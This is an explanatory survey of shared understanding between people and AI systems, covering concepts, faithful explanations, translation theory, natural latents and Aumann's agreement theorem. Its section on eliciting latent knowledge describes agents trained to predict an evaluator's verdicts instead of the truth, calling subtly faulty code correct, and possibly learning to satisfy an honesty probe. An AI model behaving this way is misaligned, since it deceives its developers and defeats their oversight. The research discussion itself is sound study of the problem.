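# Shared understanding between humans and AI systems, and whether two agents can agree on an explanation

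## What it means to share a concept or an explanation

Shared understanding between a person and an AI system means that the two apply a concept or an explanation in the same way, including to cases they have not discussed. Research on it draws on machine learning, where interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained models, and on cognitive science and philosophy, which asked much earlier how two people can tell that they mean the same thing by a word. The practical worry is that, for example, a doctor may accept a model's diagnosis, and even find its explanation convincing, when the model has sorted the patients by something the doctor would never have considered.

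Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, hold that aligning concepts comes before the better-known problem of giving AI systems human values. They point to young children who watch an adult pour equal amounts of liquid into a wide glass and a tall one and believe the tall glass now holds more. A child and an adult might both want to divide juice fairly and still disagree on how, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

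### The terms

A *representation* is an agent's internal encoding of something. A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them. When the network processes a photograph, its units take on values called activations, and the pattern of these activations is the network's representation of the photograph.

A *concept* is a unit of knowledge that sorts cases and that an agent can use in a task. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, give the example of a beak, which someone who knows what a beak is can use to identify birds. They also want a concept to be minimal, with irrelevant information removed. They test for a concept by checking whether one agent can pass it to another, who then does better at the task. Having a representation is a weaker condition than having a concept, because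 a network could contain activations that vary with whether a beak is present but not use them to label birds.

An *ontology* is the set of all the concepts an agent uses to model the world. Rane and colleagues contrast an Aristotelian physicist with a Newtonian one. Both use the word "motion", but the Aristotelian uses it to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian to explain the mechanics of projectiles, so neither can assess the other's claims in their own terms. Correcting a single definition would not fix a mismatch this large.

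An *explanation* is an account, addressed to someone, of why a system gave its output. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that in practice an account counts as an explanation only if it explains something to the person who receives it, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that different scientists may need different explanations.

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is separate from usefulness to the recipient. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) reprints part of a story by the AI researcher Donald Michie about a chess program that stored all its moves for one kind of ending in a gigantic look-up table. Its programmer invited International Masters to demonstrate the win for the side with the queen, but they failed after many attempts against a defence they found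 bizarre. A printout of the table would have explained every move faithfully but taught the masters very little.

### A wolf on grass

In a hypothetical example, a person and an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, both label the same six photographs "wolf". The person relies on the snout and ears, while the classifier's label depends on snow in the background, which appears in all six photographs. When shown a seventh photograph, of a wolf on grass, the person labels it "wolf" and the classifier labels it "husky".

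This example uses the husky and wolf classifier from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016). The researchers deliberately made it bad by training it on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

| Photograph | Person's label | Classifier's label |
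|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | wolf | wolf |
| Husky on grass | husky | husky |
| Wolf on grass | wolf | husky |
| Husky on snow | husky | wolf |

The person and the classifier gave the same answer on the first six photographs, but that is weak evidence that they share anything more. All six belong in the top row of the table, and only the bottom two rows can distinguish the person's rule from the classifier's. Sixty more photographs like them, or sixty of huskies on grass, would have left the agreement perfect. When Ribeiro and colleagues showed people ten of the real classifier's predictions, they included one photograph from each of the bottom two rows. The classifier got those two wrong and the other eight right, so an unsuspecting viewer could easily have thought it was a decent model that had made a couple of mistakes.

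Now suppose someone attaches a text generator to the classifier, and it prints "long snout, upright ears" under each of the six labels, which is the reason the person would have given. This reason is plausible and may be true of the animals, but it is unfaithful because snout and ears played no part in producing the label. So the person and the classifier can give the same answers and the same reasons while sorting pictures by different features.

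Checking faithfulness is hard in general. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe it as ideal but difficult to verify, and remark that people accept after-the-fact explanations from one another without being able to check those either. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses the example of saliency maps in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*. These maps score each pixel of a picture by how much it supposedly mattered to the model. In 2018 she and her collaborators randomised a trained network's weights, which made its predictions meaningless, but the maps looked virtually the same as before. Her group later proved that, for a class of such methods, a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the pixel. The proof does not cover LIME, the explanation tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced,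 but in Kim's tests methods of that sort did well on some datasets and tasks and badly on others, with no way to know in advance which. The husky classifier is unusual because its builders knew the right explanation beforehand.

The experiment tested what a good explanation does for people, using 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They saw the classifier's ten predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations, and answered the same questions each time. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 named snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. The shift is large, although there was no comparison group that saw the pictures twice without explanations, and the students named a feature but did not have to predict labels for new photographs.

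The students came to share an explanation of the classifier, which should let them predict that it will label a wolf on grass "husky." They did not come to share its concept of a wolf, and nobody would want them to, but a person can understand a system well and still disagree with it on every hard case.

To share the *concept*, the person and the classifier would have to sort new photographs the same way, including those of wolves on grass. Rane and colleagues recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's reason for doubting that anyone can establish this from behaviour alone. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or any number of other things that fit everything the linguist will ever observe. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it is less of a problem in practice. The realistic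 worry here was that the classifier used the snow rule, and correctly labelling a single photograph of a wolf on grass would rule that out, even though nobody can rule out every rival meaning.

Two agents can share a concept without knowing that they share it. Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti (2025), in *Mutual Understanding Between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs*, quote a definition on which mutual understanding occurs when different minds "mutually infer they agree". In this sense, *mutual understanding* is shared understanding that each agent also has grounds to believe the other has. Suppose an engineer retrains the classifier on wolves in every kind of landscape, and it now identifies them by snout and ears. A person who has seen only its labels for the six snowy pictures shares a concept with it but has no good grounds for thinking so. Before the retraining,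 the same person might have felt sure of a match that did not exist. A plain image classifier cannot take part in mutual understanding, because nothing in it represents the person. Whether a system that converses and keeps some record of its partner can do so is at least an open question.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

Kim draws the general situation as two overlapping circles. H is the set of concepts that humans have and M the set that machines have, which makes three regions:

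- H ∩ M, the concepts that both have;
- H − M, the concepts that humans have and machines lack;
- M − H, the concepts that machines have and humans lack, or *machine-only concepts*.

For the snow classifier, the person's concept of a wolf belongs in H − M. The classifier's rule does not belong in M − H, because people have the concept of snow, and so the students could name the rule as soon as they saw it. Kim's example from M − H is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. She says Go players can perhaps make sense of the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. Existing words may be enough to explain the snow rule but not whatever lay behind that move.

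Kim criticizes her own field, including much of her earlier work, for pretending that M and H were the same set and trying to force everything a model does into human terms. Hewitt and colleagues go further and expect that even concepts that seem to be in both sets would differ on careful inspection. The husky classifier is a small example. Its rule only roughly matched "snow", since a light background at the bottom of the picture had the same effect, and it would presumably have classified a husky on pale sand as a wolf.

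The picture has limits. Set membership is all or nothing, while two concepts can agree on most cases and differ on a few. H is also not really one set. Kim introduces the circles with two people from different cultures and the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that only grows with time and that she cannot convey without explaining a good deal of Korean culture. Most importantly, Hewitt and colleagues assume the difference between H and M rather than measure it. They discuss the opposing view that larger models trained on more data will close the gap on their own, and reply that machines that outperform people are likely to widen it. That seems plausible for Go but much less obvious for everyday concepts such as "wolf", where the classifier may well have needed only more varied photographs.

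### Michie's three grades

The demand that a machine be able to teach what it has learned dates back at least to 1988, when Michie set out three grades of machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) restate them in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A *weak* learner predicts better as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also expresses its hypotheses as explicit symbolic rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches the hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than a human who has only studied the data. Muggleton and colleagues judge that most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. The snow classifier would reach the strong grade if it printed its rule, but anyone who learned to recognise wolves from that rule would get worse at it. Michie's top grade therefore requires a hypothesis that improves people's performance as well as one they can learn.

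Muggleton and colleagues turned the top grade into a measurement. Let E be a set of examples and M(E) the program that a machine learns from them (M here is the learning algorithm, not Kim's set). Let C(S, E) be the mean accuracy on new cases of people from a population S who have briefly studied the examples, and C(S, M(E)) the mean accuracy of people who have briefly studied the program. The learner is ultra-strong if

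C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

They tested this on 43 cognitive science students with a made-up chemistry problem. Twenty-two of them first tried to work out the hidden rule from examples, and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after seeing the rules that a learning program had found. Practice does not seem to explain the rise, because the remaining 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. All the students knew logic and Prolog, the programming language in which the rules were written, so the result may not apply to other people. The hidden rule was the relation "grandparent" in disguise, a concept the students had known since childhood, so the experiment leaves open whether a machine can teach something from M − H.

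Later trials have been less encouraging. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-person games and found that explanations outside a certain "cognitive window" left learners significantly worse off than those who had no help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used explanations written by language models to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible locations most evenly. They also tested whether the lesson carried over to blocked water pipes and to searching an ordered list. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned alone, 62 read the generated explanations and 42 read short ones by experts. The kind of help made no significant difference in any of the three domains. In an exploratory analysis, the expert explanations,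 but not the generated ones, helped people who had started well, at least on the circuits.

The generated explanations failed to teach people, even though language models acting as judges had rated the same system's explanations above hand-written templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so this failure may not last. It seems more generally true that a high rating doesn't show that people will learn from an explanation.

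### Ways of measuring it

Researchers have tried to measure shared understanding in four main ways. Some compare similarity structure by checking whether a person and a model treat the same things as alike or different. Others measure *simulatability*, how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's outputs. Those who follow Michie teach people what a model has learned and then test them on new cases, as Schut and colleagues did when they showed chess grandmasters positions that illustrate concepts from the program AlphaZero. Others use a protocol in which the two sides respond to each other's explanations, and the sender tags each message to show whether they ratify, refute, revise or reject what the other side offered.

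## Theory: when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

A *translation* is a function that maps one agent's concepts to another's. For example, the husky classifier's label "wolf" translates roughly into English as "snow". Philosophers have long argued about whether translations always exist and whether there is ever a single correct one. In 2025 two researchers proved a theorem about when one agent can be sure of a translation before knowing anything about the other agent's concepts.

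### Rival manuals

In Quine's "gavagai" example, a linguist uses only the speakers' behaviour to write a manual that pairs their sentences with English ones. Quine claims in *Word and Object* (1960, quoted in Pagin 1995) that linguists could write different manuals "compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another".

Suppose one manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and another expression as "is the same as". A rival manual translates them as "undetached rabbit part" and "belongs to the same animal as". The linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The speaker says yes, and the answer is true under both manuals. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* adds that each manual works on its own but that they can't be mixed. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part" and the other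 expression meant "is the same as", the speaker would be claiming that the ear is the tail.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* concludes that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist lacks evidence. Quine separately claimed that two scientific theories could agree on every possible observation and still describe the world differently. The analogous claim about neural networks is easy to accept, since two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it in different ways. An engineer can find that difference by inspecting both networks, whereas Quine thought that even the complete physical facts about a speaker would not determine which translation is right.

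### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that it makes no sense to suppose that some minds have concepts that don't translate into ours at all. He tied conceptual schemes to languages. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), having different schemes then means having languages that nobody can translate into each other. Davidson asked what could show that a creature had an untranslatable language, since any evidence that its noises resist all interpretation is also evidence that they aren't speech.

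Davidson found this quick version unsatisfactory, because it comes close to making "translatable" part of the definition of "language". His longer argument starts from the interpreter's position. What a speaker says depends on both what the speaker believes and what the words mean, and the interpreter knows neither at the start. The interpreter therefore has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about the things around them, which is known as the principle of charity. The interpreter can then find particular disagreements, but only if the two already agree about most other things.

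Davidson's argument implies that Kim's two circles must overlap if M is a set of *concepts*. It still allows for M − H, the part of M outside H. Even if people lack whatever lay behind AlphaGo's move 37, they share other things with the program, such as the board, the legal moves and winning.

Davidson's argument is weaker for machines than for people, because it relies on speech as the main evidence of thought. Performance on a task can also reveal a concept before anyone has translated it, as in the test Schut and colleagues use. But an observer still has to know what counts as doing better at the task, so the test still requires some of the common background Davidson describes.

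### Reading a model's beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) applies these arguments to AI. He wants researchers to explain a system's behaviour in terms of *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition like "it is hot outside". He thinks finding a system's concepts isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if a system represents a war, it matters a great deal whether it believes the war has begun or has the war as a goal.

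His long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a second system uses the computational facts about an AI system to list that AI's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

Quine's problem also arises for logs, because different logs can predict the same move. A log on which the program wants to *lose*, and wrongly thinks that moving the queen to f8 will lose, predicts the same move. The principle of charity rules out that log, because over many games it would have to attribute mistaken beliefs to the program about almost every position. But charity does not rule out a log that replaces "win" with "reach a position that the rules score as 1". *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises this objection to Chalmers. If a system's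 attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, there may be no unique log to recover. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up this view of attitudes or defend constraints strict enough to single out one interpretation.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the milder view that there is a limit to how specifically beliefs can be attributed, without concluding that beliefs are meaningless. Someone who has left something at home may believe that it is at home, or that it is on the bed, and there may be no deeper truth about exactly which they believe. The paper also describes a more practical difficulty with inferring beliefs from actions. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can work out from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. With a language model,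 the observer is often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, and if the model only produces text, there is no separate action to check its statements against.

Researchers can look inside a model, which Quine's linguist could not do with a speaker. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter sees only behaviour, with David Lewis, who asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property off another network's activations. A probe could detect from the activations whether a given square held a black tile. When the researchers changed those activations to the pattern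 for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

That is much better evidence than moves alone, but it doesn't settle which proposition the network represents. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that probing gives very different results if researchers label the tiles "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They also worry that probes for truth might be detecting "widely believed by experts" instead. And they doubt that probes can separate belief from *acceptance*, as when a lawyer treats her client as innocent for the length of a trial. Acceptance may change with the practical stakes, but belief should not, so they want researchers to vary the context and watch what the model does.

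Chalmers concedes part of this. He says that theories which define what a state represents by how the system uses it often leave what it represents partly indeterminate, and he favours combining use with information, meaning what the state reliably varies with. He also allows that a log might need new notation for propositions that human language can't express, which is where machine-only concepts would appear.

 

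The indeterminacy seems real, but not all of it matters. Nobody needs to know whether a chess program's goal is to win or to reach a position that scores 1, because achieving one always achieves the other. But a system can believe a war will happen without wanting one, and evidence from inside and outside the system can usually help determine whether it holds the belief or the desire.

### The natural latents theorem

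In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's observation that models can make the same predictions with different internal structures. They ask which internal variables will still translate between such models.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who reason by the rules of probability. Both observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity in the agent's model that nobody observes directly but that accounts for what they do observe. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. The set-up makes two assumptions:

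- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, so that once its value is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, a die's bias mediates between its rolls. An observer who sees one roll learns about the next only by learning about the bias.

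The theorem also requires a condition called *redundancy*. A latent is redundant if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, to the extent that any one patch shows the colour. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

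Their first theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent. Information can only pass between X₁ and X₂ through Λ, and both of them contain Λ′ in full, so Λ must contain it too. A short calculation makes this exact. Pick any value v that Λ′ might take. Since Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), and these are independent given Λ,

P(Λ′ = v | Λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | Λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = v | Λ) = P(Λ′ = v | Λ)².

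Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once Λ is known, each value of Λ′ has probability 0 or 1. Λ′ is therefore a function of Λ.

Alice's latent can be translated into Bob's if Alice's is natural. A natural latent is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's, whichever mediator Bob uses.

Wentworth and Lorell then prove the converse, that Alice can have this guarantee *only* if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known it can't vary and so can't be correlated with X₂. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and the set-up already required mediation, so her latent is natural.

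The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain far more information than Alice's, in which case Alice can't recover his from hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how the agents label the values.

Real observations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once Λ is known. The redundancy error ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing just one of the observables. For two observables, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known is at most

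ε_med + 2ε_red.

Small failures of the conditions therefore cause only small failures of translation.

### A gas and a coin

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the atoms in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature precisely. For example, a cube of helium one micrometre across, at room temperature and pressure, contains about 24 million atoms, and their velocities determine the temperature to within about a twentieth of a degree. So temperature, rounded to the nearest degree or so, is very nearly redundant. It also mediates, because collisions scramble everything else, leaving the chunks' detailed states roughly independent given the temperature.

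Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature and Bob has never heard of it. If Bob tracks the average energy of an atom, the temperature is a simple multiple of that average. If Bob instead remembers the position and velocity of every atom in the first chunk, he has far more detail than Alice, but the temperature is still a function of what he knows.

Their coin example illustrates the approximate version with numbers. Carol will flip a coin in two batches of 1,000, and she treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly, since the batches are independent once it is known. The median is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median as the first.

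Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits, according to a computer calculation. Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough argument. The second batch locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the first median is in doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of a half. That has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, which gives about 0.06 bits on average. The theorem's bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, Carol needs to count the 0.058 only once, which halves the bound.

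The median is not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. If Carol knows that both batches came up mostly heads and then learns that the first had 950 heads, she should expect the second to have nearer 950 than 550. The example illustrates the theorem that a mediator determines anything redundant. It also shows that translation depends mostly on redundancy. Someone who thought of coins only as "heads coins" or "tails coins" would have a cruder concept than Carol's, but Carol could nearly always work out which kind they meant.

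### Two tests that agree on 90% of patients

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that quantity is known.

Suppose two medical tests are each positive for half of all patients and agree on 90% of them. Then 45% of patients test positive twice, 45% test negative twice, and 5% get each of the two mixed results. Any quantity that each test reveals on its own must have the same value for a positive first test as for a positive second test, since some patients have both. Every other combination of results also occurs in some patients, so the quantity must have the same value for every result. A constant can't explain why the tests agree on 90% of patients instead of 50%, so there is no exact natural latent.

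Alice thinks the first test detects the illness perfectly and the second makes mistakes on a tenth of patients. Bob thinks the reverse. They make identical predictions about test results, and both of their latents mediate between the tests. But they disagree about who is ill in one case out of ten, and Alice's "illness" can't be written as a function of Bob's.

Approximate natural latents are not much help here either. The errors for three candidates are as follows:

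| Candidate latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 |
| The result of the first test | 0 | 0.47 |
| A hidden illness that each test gets wrong 5.3% of the time | 0 | 0.30 |

More observations can fix this failure. Suppose the hidden illness in the last row is real, and each patient takes ten such tests that make mistakes independently. If the tests are split into two batches of five, each batch's majority result is wrong for only about one patient in 700, so the illness is very nearly a natural latent between the batches. Alice's old theory also fails, because it implies that the second and third tests agree on 82% of patients, when they actually agree on 90%. Wentworth and Lorell recommend similar grouping for 1,000 rolls of a die, because their error bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows.

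### What the theorem assumes

The agents must already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. If a model predicts far better than a person, the two don't meet this condition in the domain where the person would most like a translation. The next section covers the separate question of whether two agents who exchange opinions will come to agree on probabilities.

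The guarantee also requires both agents to divide the observations in the same way. Suppose X₁ is the positions of all the gas atoms and X₂ is their velocities. In an ideal gas in a fixed container, the positions carry no information about the temperature, so temperature is no longer redundant. The positions and velocities are also independent of each other, so Bob needs no latent to connect them and may have nothing from which Alice could recover temperature.

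Mediation is also a demanding condition. A trained network doesn't come with a list of its latent variables, so researchers would have to find activations that play this role and check that they leave no unexplained connection between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that different networks converge on similar representations. They also expect systems with limited capacity to favour natural latents, the smallest mediators available, but this expectation is an intuition they have not proved.

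Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Suppose Bob's latent is an encrypted copy of the full state of the first chunk of gas. It mediates, and it determines the temperature, but Alice could not compute the temperature from it without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard. A translation might also be far too complicated for a person to follow.

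In Quine's rabbit example, a rabbit is present exactly when undetached rabbit parts are, so each variable is a function of the other and the theorem treats them as the same latent. That seems good enough for anyone who wants to know whether there is a rabbit, but it doesn't answer Quine's question about what the word means.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

A translation is of little use if the model won't give honest answers in the shared vocabulary. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the questioner. The task is to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its questioner can't observe.

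In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem by representing an environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which, with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. In one of their examples, an AI weather reporter has to answer questions about the weather. It and its developers see the same measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Neither observes whether the sun was shining, but the agent may be able to infer it because sunshine affects the measurements. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature, but their feedback on sunshine can't depend directly on the truth.

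Friedl and colleagues distinguish *truthful* answers, which are correct, from *honest* ones, which report whatever the agent thinks most likely. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. They prove that, in suitable environments, the two coincide for agents that are capable enough and have enough information to identify the right answer. This suggests that rewarding true answers could train agents to be honest.

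The problem arises with questions whose answers the developers can't check. In another of their examples, an agent learns to say whether code is correct from labels provided by a human engineer. If every training label is right, an agent that reports whether the code is correct gets full marks, and so does an agent that predicts what the engineer would say. They differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the honest agent calls "incorrect" and the other calls "correct". The six photographs of wolves on snow present the same difficulty, but there the developers can add a photograph of a wolf on grass. Here they can't add an example that separates the two agents, because they would label it wrongly.

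Friedl and colleagues call the agent that predicts the engineer an *evaluation simulator*. Their impossibility theorem has three main assumptions:

- The training reward is 1 if the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training conditions but does make them in some other conditions.
- The training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs optimally in training.

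The theorem is that such a strategy *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove it, Friedl and colleagues define one goal that rewards the true answer and another that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same behaviour is best for both goals as long as the evaluator is always right, but the goals require different answers when the evaluator makes mistakes. An agent that pursues agreement with the evaluator everywhere is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy could produce it.

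A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, *every* robustly capable agent is dishonest. For example, an engineer who always overlooks a certain kind of bug would reward the agent for calling code with that bug correct, and a sufficiently capable agent would call it correct. The theorem needs extra technical conditions, such as that the agent's answers don't affect the world they are about and that the best policy depends on what the world is like. If the mistakes are random and nobody can predict them, a robustly capable agent may still be honest.

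The impossibility theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability that training will go wrong, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from two assumptions: the developers' strategy is indifferent, meaning it can't rule out any agent that performs optimally in training, and one of those agents is an evaluation simulator. The theorem does show that perfect feedback is not enough to guarantee honesty, so developers who want a guarantee need some further reason to expect it. If they knew, for instance, that their training algorithm favoured honest agents over evaluation simulators, their strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

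Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as another source of feedback. A reliable thought log would let developers directly compare an agent's answers with its beliefs. But a probe trained on cases that people can check might also be wrong about the cases they can't, and an agent might learn to satisfy the probe.

The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem deals with part of that question, but it doesn't guarantee a translation even for sunshine in the weather example. Neither the temperature alone nor the rainfall alone is enough to tell for certain whether the sun was shining, so sunshine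 is not a natural latent over those two measurements.

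## Theory: whether honest conversation ends in agreement

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree about how likely something is. Later work shows that such people can reach agreement by exchanging surprisingly few messages. However, they can agree on an answer without either learning what the other knows.

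### Aumann's theorem

An agent's *prior* is the probability it gives each possible state of the world before it has any evidence. Its *posterior* for an event is the probability it gives that event after considering its evidence. Two agents have a *common prior* if their priors are identical. A fact is *common knowledge* between Alice and Bob if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

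Aumann's theorem is that if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

He illustrates it with a coin of unknown bias. Alice and Bob treat every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Alice gets heads, so she gives a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss. Bob gets tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. They reach 1/2 by taking both tosses into account, not by averaging their numbers. If both had seen heads and said 2/3, both would have moved up to 3/4.

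Common knowledge requires more than two people knowing the same thing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates this in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* with two children who both have muddy foreheads. A teacher tells them that at least one of them has a muddy forehead and asks each whether their own is muddy. Neither knows. When the teacher asks again, both know, because each reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen that and known the answer the first time. Both children could see that at least one forehead was muddy before the teacher spoke, so the announcement helped them only by making that fact common knowledge.

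### A conversation about nine states

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their posteriors, and there are finitely many possible states, they always reach agreement after finitely many announcements. They restate this result in *Rational Dialogues* (2023).

Their 1982 example has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and the agents want to know whether the true state is in {3,4}. Alice can tell only which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Bob can tell only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Each knows which sets the other can tell apart. The true state is 1.

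| Announcement | Reason | States that someone who heard only the conversation could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | One of her three states, 3, is in the event | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | Two of his four states, 3 and 4, are in the event | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | She still can't separate 1, 2 and 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | He can now rule out 4 | 1 to 3 |

Before either spoke, Bob knew that Alice would say 1/3, because she would say it whether she had seen {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. Alice knew that Bob would say 1/2. They could know each other's posteriors and still disagree because Bob couldn't tell whether Alice knew his. His announcement removes that doubt. If the true state were 4, Alice would have started with {4,5,6}, learned from Bob's "1/2" that the state was 4, and then said 1. When she repeats 1/3, Bob learns that the state isn't 4.

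To prove Aumann's theorem, suppose Alice's and Bob's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, and let S be the set of states that this common knowledge leaves open. S is made up of whole cells of Alice's information, which are sets of states she can't tell apart. Her posterior is q₁ in each of these cells, so the probability of the event given S, which is an average of her posteriors across them, is also q₁. The same reasoning about Bob's cells shows that this probability is q₂. Alice and Bob have the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

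It is hard to tell from a transcript whether two agents have finished learning from each other. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite list of alternating probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation. The only exception is a list in which one agent claims certainty, by saying 0 or 1, and the next speaker doesn't agree. In one of their examples, the agents say 1/4 four times in a row, and then both say 3/4.

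### How long agreement takes

A conversation that always ends might still last for centuries. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that this is why honest people disagree, and ended up proving the opposite. He asks when two agents' estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they need at most

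1/(δε²)

messages. For a fixed δ, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε², however much each agent knows. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, for example, they need at most 64 messages.

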